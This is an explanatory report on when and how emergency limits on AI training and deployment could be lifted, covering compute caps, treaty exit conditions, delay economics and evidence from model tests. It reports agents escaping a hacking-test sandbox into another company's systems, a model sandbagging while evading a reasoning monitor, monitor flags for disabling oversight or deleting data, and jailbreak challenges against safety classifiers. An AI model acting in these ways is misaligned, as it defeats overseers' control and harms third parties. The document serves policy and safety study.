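# Lifting Emergency Restrictions on AI Training and Deployment: Conditions, Phases and Approvals

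## What emergency restrictions on AI are and how they can end

An emergency restriction on AI is a limit on training, using or sharing AI systems that a government, a group of states or a developer imposes quickly after an incident or the discovery of a new danger. It can halt the training of new models, cap the computing power used to train them, withdraw a model already in use, limit who may use it, or limit the supply of chips. These restrictions are usually meant to be temporary, so someone must later decide when the restricted activities may resume, in what order and with whose approval.

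That decision became a practical matter in 2026. In June, a US government order took two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, out of service for less than three weeks. Over the summer, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI halted parts of their own training. No country has yet halted AI development nationwide, either alone or jointly with others. Restrictions on that scale have only been proposed.

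### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages, and the first large stage is pre-training. Developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections whenever the network makes mistakes. These connection strengths, called weights, are stored as a file of numbers, and that file is the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

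Post-training comes after pre-training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a restriction on pre-training alone would miss much of the progress. RL can also be hazardous during training itself, because developers often let the model run code and use tools.

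The developer then deploys the finished model, or puts it into use. The first users are often the developer's own staff, and outsiders know little about this internal use. A ban on public release does not cover internal use unless it is written to include it. Developers can release a model to the public in two ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send requests through a website or programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

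*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) divides the powers an authority might need into restricting training, restricting post-training, and restricting inference, which means running a model that already exists. Training is the easiest to police because it needs so much hardware in one place. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A government therefore has to watch a modest number of very large sites to stop training, but it may have to find small clusters anywhere to stop people from running a model already in circulation.

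### The kinds of restriction, and what each can undo

A halt to training is technically simple to reverse. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, so they can resume from a saved copy, though they lose time and money. Halts can also be partial. OpenAI's 2026 pause stopped RL on its newest models for two weeks while smaller work continued. But a halt does nothing about a model that already exists. Deleting the model may not reassure anyone, since ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem.

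A compute cap lets training continue up to a limit, usually set as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that one training run may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP and would monitor training runs from 10²² FLOP, about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a week. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but operations are easier to define and count. A cap can instead apply to the hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers can get around a cap on operations by using them more efficiently, and a cap on hardware by running the chips for longer.

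Regulators can raise a compute cap by changing one number, but a fixed cap allows more capable models over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett puts this reduction at a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, depending on the estimate. At those rates, a cap left unchanged for two years would allow models that would have needed between 9 and 3,600 times as much compute when the cap began. The true effect might be smaller, since caps may themselves slow the discovery of better algorithms, as the study of algorithmic innovation suggests, but nobody can make researchers forget methods they already know. Regulators may therefore need to lower a cap to keep models at the same level of capability, which is why Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want an expert panel to revise the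 limit regularly.

Whether a released model can be withdrawn depends almost entirely on who holds the weights. Anthropic switched off its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. If it had published the weights, no order could have withdrawn the models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer also can't see how people use an open model, and a repair reaches only those users who choose to install it. Anyone with the skill and hardware can train the safeguards out and share the altered copy. Stealing the weights has much the same effect as publishing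 them, and theft is hard to rule out when the file for a leading open model is only about one terabyte.

Other developers can train a smaller model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model remains usable after the original goes offline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which as few as 1,000 examples were enough to produce a highly capable model.

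Limits on who may use a model are milder than withdrawal. In June 2026 OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A developer can widen or narrow such a group as long as it hosts the model and can tell its users apart. The June order against Anthropic barred only foreign nationals, but the company shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. If a developer gives the weights themselves to a limited group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but would struggle to confirm that no member had made another copy.

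Limits on chips act at the earliest stage of the AI supply chain. They include export controls, production quotas and, in one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues describe, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. An authority can lift any of these by decree, though lifting a production halt would not replace the chips that went unmade. Restoring limits after lifting them is harder. Tracking new chips as they leave a few factories is manageable, but Barnett thinks that widespread diffusion of hardware might be effectively irreversible. The effects of briefly relaxing chip controls could therefore last for years after the controls are restored.

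### The ways a restriction can end

Six routes lead out of a restriction. They differ most in what happens if the responsible people do nothing.

| Route | What happens | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The restriction lapses on a date written into it | It ends |
| Revocation | Whoever imposed the restriction withdraws it | It continues |
| Exemption | Named users or activities fall outside it | It continues for everyone |
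| Licence | The activity stays forbidden in general, and an authority permits it case by case | Nobody may proceed |
| Raised limit | A cap moves up, in one step or several | The old cap stays |
| Condition met | The facts satisfy a test set in advance | The outcome depends on whether the change is automatic or needs a decision |

Some of these overlap. A cap raised high enough no longer restricts anyone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore separates relaxation conditions, which loosen a restriction by a step, from termination conditions, which end it. Exemptions and licences can leave a restriction formally in force long after most of the restricted work has resumed.

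Real cases combine these routes. The US government first allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the order entirely after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic has also used conditions internally. After its own incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

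### Why the end is hard to design

Officials write emergency restrictions in response to dangers they have only just learned of. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the models' launch, and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company inferred that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It argued that the flaws found in this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. This is one side's account of a dispute, but in general, people who disagree about why a restriction exists will also disagree about what would show that the reason has gone. If the reason is secret, outsiders cannot check either claim. Fortune (2026) described the US restrictions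 of that summer as having few rules and little transparency.

Delay also has drawbacks. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, listed later access to better drug development, education and legal services among them. It also predicted a "What Next?" problem. As a fixed end date approaches, some people want an extension, some want the limits lifted, and others want different rules, so companies cannot plan their hiring or research. An expiry date settles little beyond when this debate will happen. If restrictions apply to only some developers, less cautious competitors may also catch up.

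Lifting restrictions too early can cause damage that no later order can repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. The report is concerned with imposing rules, but the same dilemma arises when lifting them. Barnett adds that no clear markers precede a point of no return, and he recommends caution for that reason. His argument is strongest for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer can switch off a hosted model that returned too soon, although harm done in the meantime remains. It therefore seems reasonable to demand much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before allowing a hosted model to return.

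### Who imposes the restriction

A developer's own halt is the easiest to end, since the company can restart the work on its own judgement. It can invite outside review, as Anthropic did by agreeing to work with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but no rival has to follow its example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused after the 2023 letter, because none could be confident that the others would.

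Developers might agree to stop together. In the United States, a court could treat that agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law prohibits. Felstead notes that a statute requiring the halt would largely remove this problem. He also quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

A government order binds the companies in its jurisdiction whether or not they agree, and they cannot lift it themselves. It has no force over developers abroad. An agreement between states could cover them too, but each state would want proof that the others had stopped and, later, a shared way to decide when all could start again. So far, such agreements exist only as drafts.

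The AI restrictions that have ended lasted days or weeks, and each covered a single company. The withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted 19 days from the order to restored access. OpenAI's general RL pause lasted two weeks, though its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, and at the start of September some were still paused pending manual review or better monitoring. Throughout the June suspension, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or a competitor's.

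## Writing the conditions for lifting

Officials and companies can negotiate the end of a restriction as they go if it lasts only a few weeks, but one that may last for years needs a written test for ending it. The officials who imposed it may have left office by then, and the companies it restricts need to know what they are working towards. Few such tests exist. One AI developer has promised to "pause development when necessary", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the promise because the company does not explain what would trigger a pause or how it would carry one out. Without knowing the trigger, nobody can tell when development should resume.

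The fullest treatment of the question is Lennart Finke's 2026 paper on how international limits on AI could end. It examines nine treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Paris Agreement and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None states what the parties must achieve for the treaty to end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. Drafters of an AI agreement therefore have little to copy, and almost all the evidence on this subject consists of proposals and models.

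### Four tests of a good condition

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used in a training run and to raise the cap in steps. Some countries outside the agreement have a modest ability to build frontier models. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. In this setting, a condition for relaxing the cap should pass four tests.

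- **Accuracy.** The condition should come true when the danger has been dealt with, and not before. That is hard to define when one government fears engineered pandemics and another fears mass unemployment. The condition must also withstand manipulation. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy its wording whatever its purpose, and opponents of AI may try to keep it unmet after the danger has passed.
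- **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has come true, on evidence that rivals trust. This often conflicts with accuracy. Anyone can check a date, but a date reveals nothing about danger.
- **Preservation of sovereignty.** Governments should keep enough control over their own affairs to be willing to stay. A country that sees no way out of an agreement is more likely to break it.
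- **Precedent.** Governments will trust a condition more if something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they were less afraid, the last three tests would matter more. If they expected large benefits from AI, accuracy would matter more, because they would lose more if a condition stayed unmet after the danger had passed.

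Verifiability may deserve to rank higher than third. If countries keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations, other countries must be able to recognise a violation. A government that wanted to resume early could claim that an ambiguous condition had been met.

### Seven kinds of condition

Finke then grades seven kinds of condition against the four tests. The grades are one author's qualitative judgements.

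| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
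| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

An agreement with no ending condition can still end if all its members consent. Their consent would be some sign that the danger had fallen, which explains the medium grade for accuracy, but the limits might outlast the danger. The paper rates precedent for this option as low in its text but medium in its table.

A fixed time limit is easy to check and has worked in other treaties. It scores low on accuracy because the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Developers who expect the restrictions to lapse can also use the wait to prepare to expand, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. Another common treaty clause lets a single country withdraw after extraordinary events, without testing whether the danger has passed.

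One possible condition for lifting restrictions is an absence of incidents. People would probably go on using existing models under a compute cap, so any harm would be visible. But as Finke acknowledges, a lack of incidents with today's models is little evidence about stronger ones, so a medium grade for accuracy seems generous. The high grade for verifiability is also doubtful, since investigators may disagree about whether a system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could even cause incidents on purpose. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, lists 370 incidents for 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. At that rate, a condition requiring no incidents would probably never be met, so drafters would have to set a limit on their number or severity.

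Under the global project condition, countries would lift the limits once they had replaced competing companies with a shared, supervised effort. Countries could easily check whether such a project existed, but few governments would want to create an organisation that might become more powerful than they are. If the condition named a particular country as a required member, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

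Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Preparedness covers technical safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and job losses. It is hard to decide how much progress is enough. Governments could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke words this test backwards, because his version would end the agreement if keeping it made extinction much less likely. A sensible version would end the agreement once keeping it no longer reduced the risk by much. Even then, governments might weigh the risks differently from the council, and the prospect of being overruled could stop them from signing.

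A narrower approach would give the council a list of technical problems and relax the limits as researchers solve them. Finke describes three lines of research that might supply such problems:

- Researchers could try to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements. They would extract the algorithms a neural network has learned, rewrite them as code and attach a proof that a computer can check.
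- Developers could show that their safeguards resist jailbreaks.
- Researchers could identify all the concepts a model uses and show that these explain its answers.

The second is the easiest to turn into a test, but a pass can still mislead. In the *Constitutional Classifiers* experiments that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model. Many obtained some harmful answers, but nobody obtained them for all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A system that failed the public test would therefore have met a condition based only on the first one. Finke does not recommend any of these technical conditions yet, and considers none of them sufficient by itself.

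Under the last kind of condition, which Finke calls deference to a later specification, countries impose the limits now and agree to write the ending conditions later. The nearest precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke would start with binding limits instead, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. This option has no grades for accuracy or verifiability because its conditions have not been written yet.

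### The five-year recommendation

Finke recommends combining several of these. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the member countries would have to agree to them. If they did not, they could agree to extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events. The plan gives researchers time to see how safety work progresses under the limits, but it leaves Finke's top-ranked question, whether the conditions accurately track the danger, open for those five years.

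Under this plan, the organisation created by the member countries could not overrule them, because it only makes proposals. Finke chose this arrangement so that the organisation could not impose conditions that were too strict or too lax. Governments could still put pressure on it while it drafted its proposals. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how dependent such a body might be. The United States and China would initially make up the council that appoints the head of its technical body and can dismiss them. The council's members would also fund the technical body, and either country could veto its decisions. Experts in that position could publish an unwelcome finding, but they could not act on it against either country's wishes. Secure funding, fixed terms without dismissal and a duty to publish drafts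 before governments comment on them would give the organisation more independence.

Deadlock is a more serious problem. Under Finke's plan, even an extension requires agreement, so the limits would end if the countries agreed on nothing. A government that opposed the limits could end them by rejecting every proposal. Finke also doesn't say whether a second extension could follow the first. One variation in the paper would let a chosen subset of members approve the conditions, so a single small country couldn't block them. But conditions approved without the United States or China would probably not hold.

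Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the limits continue by default. The treaty has no end date, and amending it requires consensus on the council, so a single government could keep the limits in place by objecting. A compromise might keep the existing cap in force for short periods and let a large majority end any of them. That would still favour continued limits, but one government could not prolong them indefinitely.

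Five years may also be longer than an agreement can last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later can advance much faster. The rival would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader if it cheated at the start, but fewer than six if it cheated after two years. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond.

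Shorter warning times require closer monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, still well short of five years, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the limit rises from 19 months to about 25.

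The figures come from an illustrative scenario, so the exact months matter little, but the mechanism would apply to any pause during which countries keep adding chips. A five-year agreement would therefore probably need limits on chip production as well as on training, or very cheap monitoring. Plan A, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, has the same problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal in July. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would sign an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause, but it would also last five years.

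### Conditions that may never come true

Other proposals set no date and keep the limits until AI is safe enough. The authors of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, led by Aaron Scher, say that the conditions for lifting their limits may include:

- a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a record of solving problems over several years
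- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously.

Governments might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability. These conditions appear in the authors' explanation of the plan, but the treaty's article on duration states only that the treaty is unlimited in time and how a country may withdraw. The authors leave the details open and do not define "strong" or "established".

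They expect that the halt could last decades. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Governments could still end a long halt early if they came to think a shorter one was safe. Some critics argue that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. The authors reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems doing the research might also be misaligned.

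The campaign group PauseAI (2024) goes further and would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if their safety "can be guaranteed". It counts a model as more powerful if it has over a trillion parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Even safe systems would need strong democratic control. The proposal does not define a guarantee. The strictest reading is a mathematical proof of safety, which is why people describe this position as waiting for "provably safe" AI. Finke notes that many AI developers treat such proofs as out of reach.

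According to Finke, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues that people should never build some kinds of AI, so limits on them need no ending condition. Scher and his co-authors instead list it among proposals to prevent superintelligence until people are ready. If a ban is to last only until then, its drafters need to include a test of readiness.

Critics object that conditions like these amount to a permanent ban, because no developer can guarantee the safety of a complex new technology and a cautious expert can always ask for another year of research. A permanent ban would also harm people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence might prevent many of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence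 and about 1,400 years with it. Building it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit under the same formula would be 33%. Bostrom also counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and counting them could make a long delay worthwhile even for a small reduction in risk.

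Supporters of a long halt reply that it need not be permanent and would leave much of AI unrestricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using current models and would exempt uses such as self-driving cars. The paper treats even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, since other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks.

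The objection is correct about PauseAI's proposal if alignment turns out to be impossible, and the group accepts this, saying that such systems should then never be trained. Scher and his co-authors want the halt to end eventually, but under their plan one council member could block every relaxation, so the halt could become permanent in practice. Drafters could reduce that danger by setting a maximum acceptable risk instead of requiring guarantees, and by writing separate conditions for different types of system. Developers might then resume work on the safer types while the limits on the most dangerous ones remained.

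### What a month of waiting is worth

Setting a maximum acceptable risk requires deciding how long it is worth waiting to reduce the risk further. That depends on the cost of delay, the cost of a disaster, and how much the delay lowers the chance of one. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month of delay costs $20 billion in lost benefits and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. Another month is then worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points ($20 billion divided by $10 trillion). Cutting the chance from 5% to 4% would avoid an expected loss of $100 billion, five times the cost of the month's delay, but cutting it to 4.9% would avoid only $10 billion, half the cost.

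The answer changes as the wait continues. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 5% and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each month.

| Share of remaining risk removed each month | Months worth waiting | Chance of disaster at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 5 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.3% |

The longest wait is justified when safety work moves at a moderate speed. When it is very slow, even the first month of delay reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and when it is very fast, little risk remains after a few months. Bostrom found the same pattern in a more detailed model based on years of life, in which the best delay was usually less than ten years. The calculation can also favor lifting the limits while the danger is still high. In the top row, the limits are lifted despite a 5% chance of disaster because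 waiting does so little to reduce it. Governments that find this unacceptable need to set a maximum level of risk as well as compare the benefits and drawbacks of waiting.

Developers may be unable to meet a risk ceiling in time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a scenario in which developers must keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month and finish no more than 12 months behind their normal schedule. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous. Developers would need at least 17 months to fix this, even if they put all their computing power into safety research. They have 30 months in total, including the time needed to build the model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, they could not meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

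As Gan notes, nobody has measured that productivity, so nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world. This is the largest gap in the simple calculation. The calculation also treats waiting as safe, even though models already in use can cause harm during a pause and a competitor may catch up.

A month's delay could do more or less harm than it first appears. Reed, summarising a podcast interview, reports the view that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if training stopped, which would make delay less harmful. IFP, a US think tank, argues that slowing the riskiest research need not slow innovation overall if companies move the staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing models. But some people would die waiting for treatments that more capable AI might have found, and an estimate of lost income would not count those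 deaths.

Putting a price on a disaster is even harder. If it were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, a month's delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.02 percentage points to be worth its cost, and the calculation would favor a longer wait in every row of the table. No sum of money obviously represents human extinction. The calculation also ignores what people might learn by waiting, and that a disaster, unlike a delay, may be irreversible. It is therefore most useful for showing which assumptions opposing sides disagree about.

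### Making a vague condition checkable

A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The second requirement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, what they would be agreeing to or who would ask them, so supporters and opponents of lifting the prohibition could both cite the same survey as proof that they were right.

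A treaty could replace it with a clause like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

> Every six months, the 30 members of the review panel vote by secret ballot on this question: "If developers train and use models at the next cap, with the safeguards in Annex A, will the added chance of an AI disaster killing a million people within five years be below 1 in 1,000?" If at least 24 members vote yes, the cap on training compute rises by one step 60 days later. Otherwise, it stays where it is until the next vote. The panel publishes its reasons. The United States and China each appoint ten members, and the other parties together appoint ten. Nobody who has worked for an AI developer in the past three years may serve.

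This version covers only the next step, so the panel does not have to judge superintelligence as a whole. Everyone can check the result of the vote and knows what happens if it fails. Agreeing on such numbers in advance may also be easier than agreeing about the future. IFP argues that people who disagree about what AI will soon be able to do may still accept the same threshold for slowing AI research.

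The clause has weaknesses too. Seven votes can block a change, so one government's ten appointees could block it together, although a secret ballot would make it harder for that government to enforce its instructions. Excluding recent employees of AI companies reduces conflicts of interest but removes many of the people who know the newest models best. Public support would need a separate test, such as a vote in each country's legislature.

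The panel cannot measure a chance of 1 in 1,000 directly. The clause makes it easy to verify that the experts agree, but they could still be wrong. Drafters could rely less on expert judgement by adding a second requirement, such as a jailbreak test open to the public, and raising the cap only when both requirements are met.

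## Judging whether the conditions have been met

A review panel has to infer the chance of a disaster from indirect evidence. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and know how aircraft tend to fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that AI developers have no such records. Their systems may also fail in ways nobody has seen before. A panel would have to work from the developer's account of what went wrong, tests of the model and its safeguards, and an argument that connects them. Almost all practical experience with such judgments comes from AI companies' decisions about their own models in 2025 and 2026.

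### Finding and fixing the cause

The most direct evidence that a fix works comes from recreating the incident with the fix in place. OpenAI did something close to this after an incident in July 2026, when its agents, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after retrospective testing, the company concluded that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents had been running without them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

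A test like this shows that one route is closed. By late September another OpenAI agent had gotten through a gap in the company's network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A panel should therefore ask whether a fix covers the whole class of failure. OpenAI's response, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, includes alignment research and monitoring of the models' reasoning as well as the security of research environments. Each needs its own evidence, because a tighter network doesn't stop a model from looking for a way out.

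### What capability tests can show

If a model lacks the skill to do serious harm, weak safeguards matter less. But it is much easier for a test to prove that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and risks, describes the capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, extra training or longer runs might reveal greater capability.

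Astra's hacking results were clear. It got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

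Other scores depend on how testers count refusals. One set of 60 questions covers the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, and OpenAI compares models' scores with an expert score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The company used the higher figure, the cautious choice, but a developer keen to restart could report the lower one.

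A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, but nearly all of those from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted. Still, Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was underperforming on safety tasks. A low score on a dangerous skill is therefore only a weak reason to lift a restriction, though a high score is a strong reason to keep one.

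### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures a day at ten million uses |
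|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the trials cannot rule out any rate below it. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

In its largest test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra carry out the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave no 4s, the grade for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the formula, the rate of such flags could still be 0.0055%, or about 550 a day at ten million uses a day. The monitor gave 34 grades of 3, for actions such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission. That is 0.063% of tasks, which would be about 6,300 a day. These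 daily figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the public uses Astra differently from OpenAI's engineers and a monitor can miss misbehaviour or raise false alarms.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Running one scenario 3,000 times mostly shows how the model behaves in that scenario.

Trials are not independent when someone is attacking the system, because attackers study each refusal and change their next attempt. Once an attack works, the attacker can repeat it or publish it, and the safeguard's failure rate for that kind of request can jump from almost zero to almost 100%. For safeguards against deliberate misuse, the effort needed to find the first working attack is therefore a more useful measure than the share of attempts blocked.

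### Attacks on safeguards

The test that Finke suggests as a model for a relaxation condition was an early attempt to measure that effort. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected version of Claude to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finke's figure of 3,000 hours for this test is cautious, and the researchers' best estimate is about 4,700. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with similar detail to the unprotected model's.

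Anthropic then opened a similar challenge to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The safeguards held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four participants got past them on all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Finke's summary misstates the number of questions and the timing.

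The two tests took broadly similar effort but produced opposite results, so a number of hours alone would be a poor condition. Some features of the public challenge favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. The one-week limit worked against the attackers, since real attackers have longer.

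A condition should also specify which attacker it is meant to stop, because that determines what counts as a successful jailbreak. The programmer Willison objected that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Both positions make sense, but for different attackers, since an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer.

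Later tests at Anthropic show that results depend heavily on who attacks the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a new test of safeguards of the 2025 type, which recorded 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries, or one in about 53,000. Four of those breaks worked on every target question, so the low rate is less reassuring than it would be for random errors. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version of the new system in over 1,700 hours. Paid testers had also found none for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme then found several, with considerable effort and automated tools.

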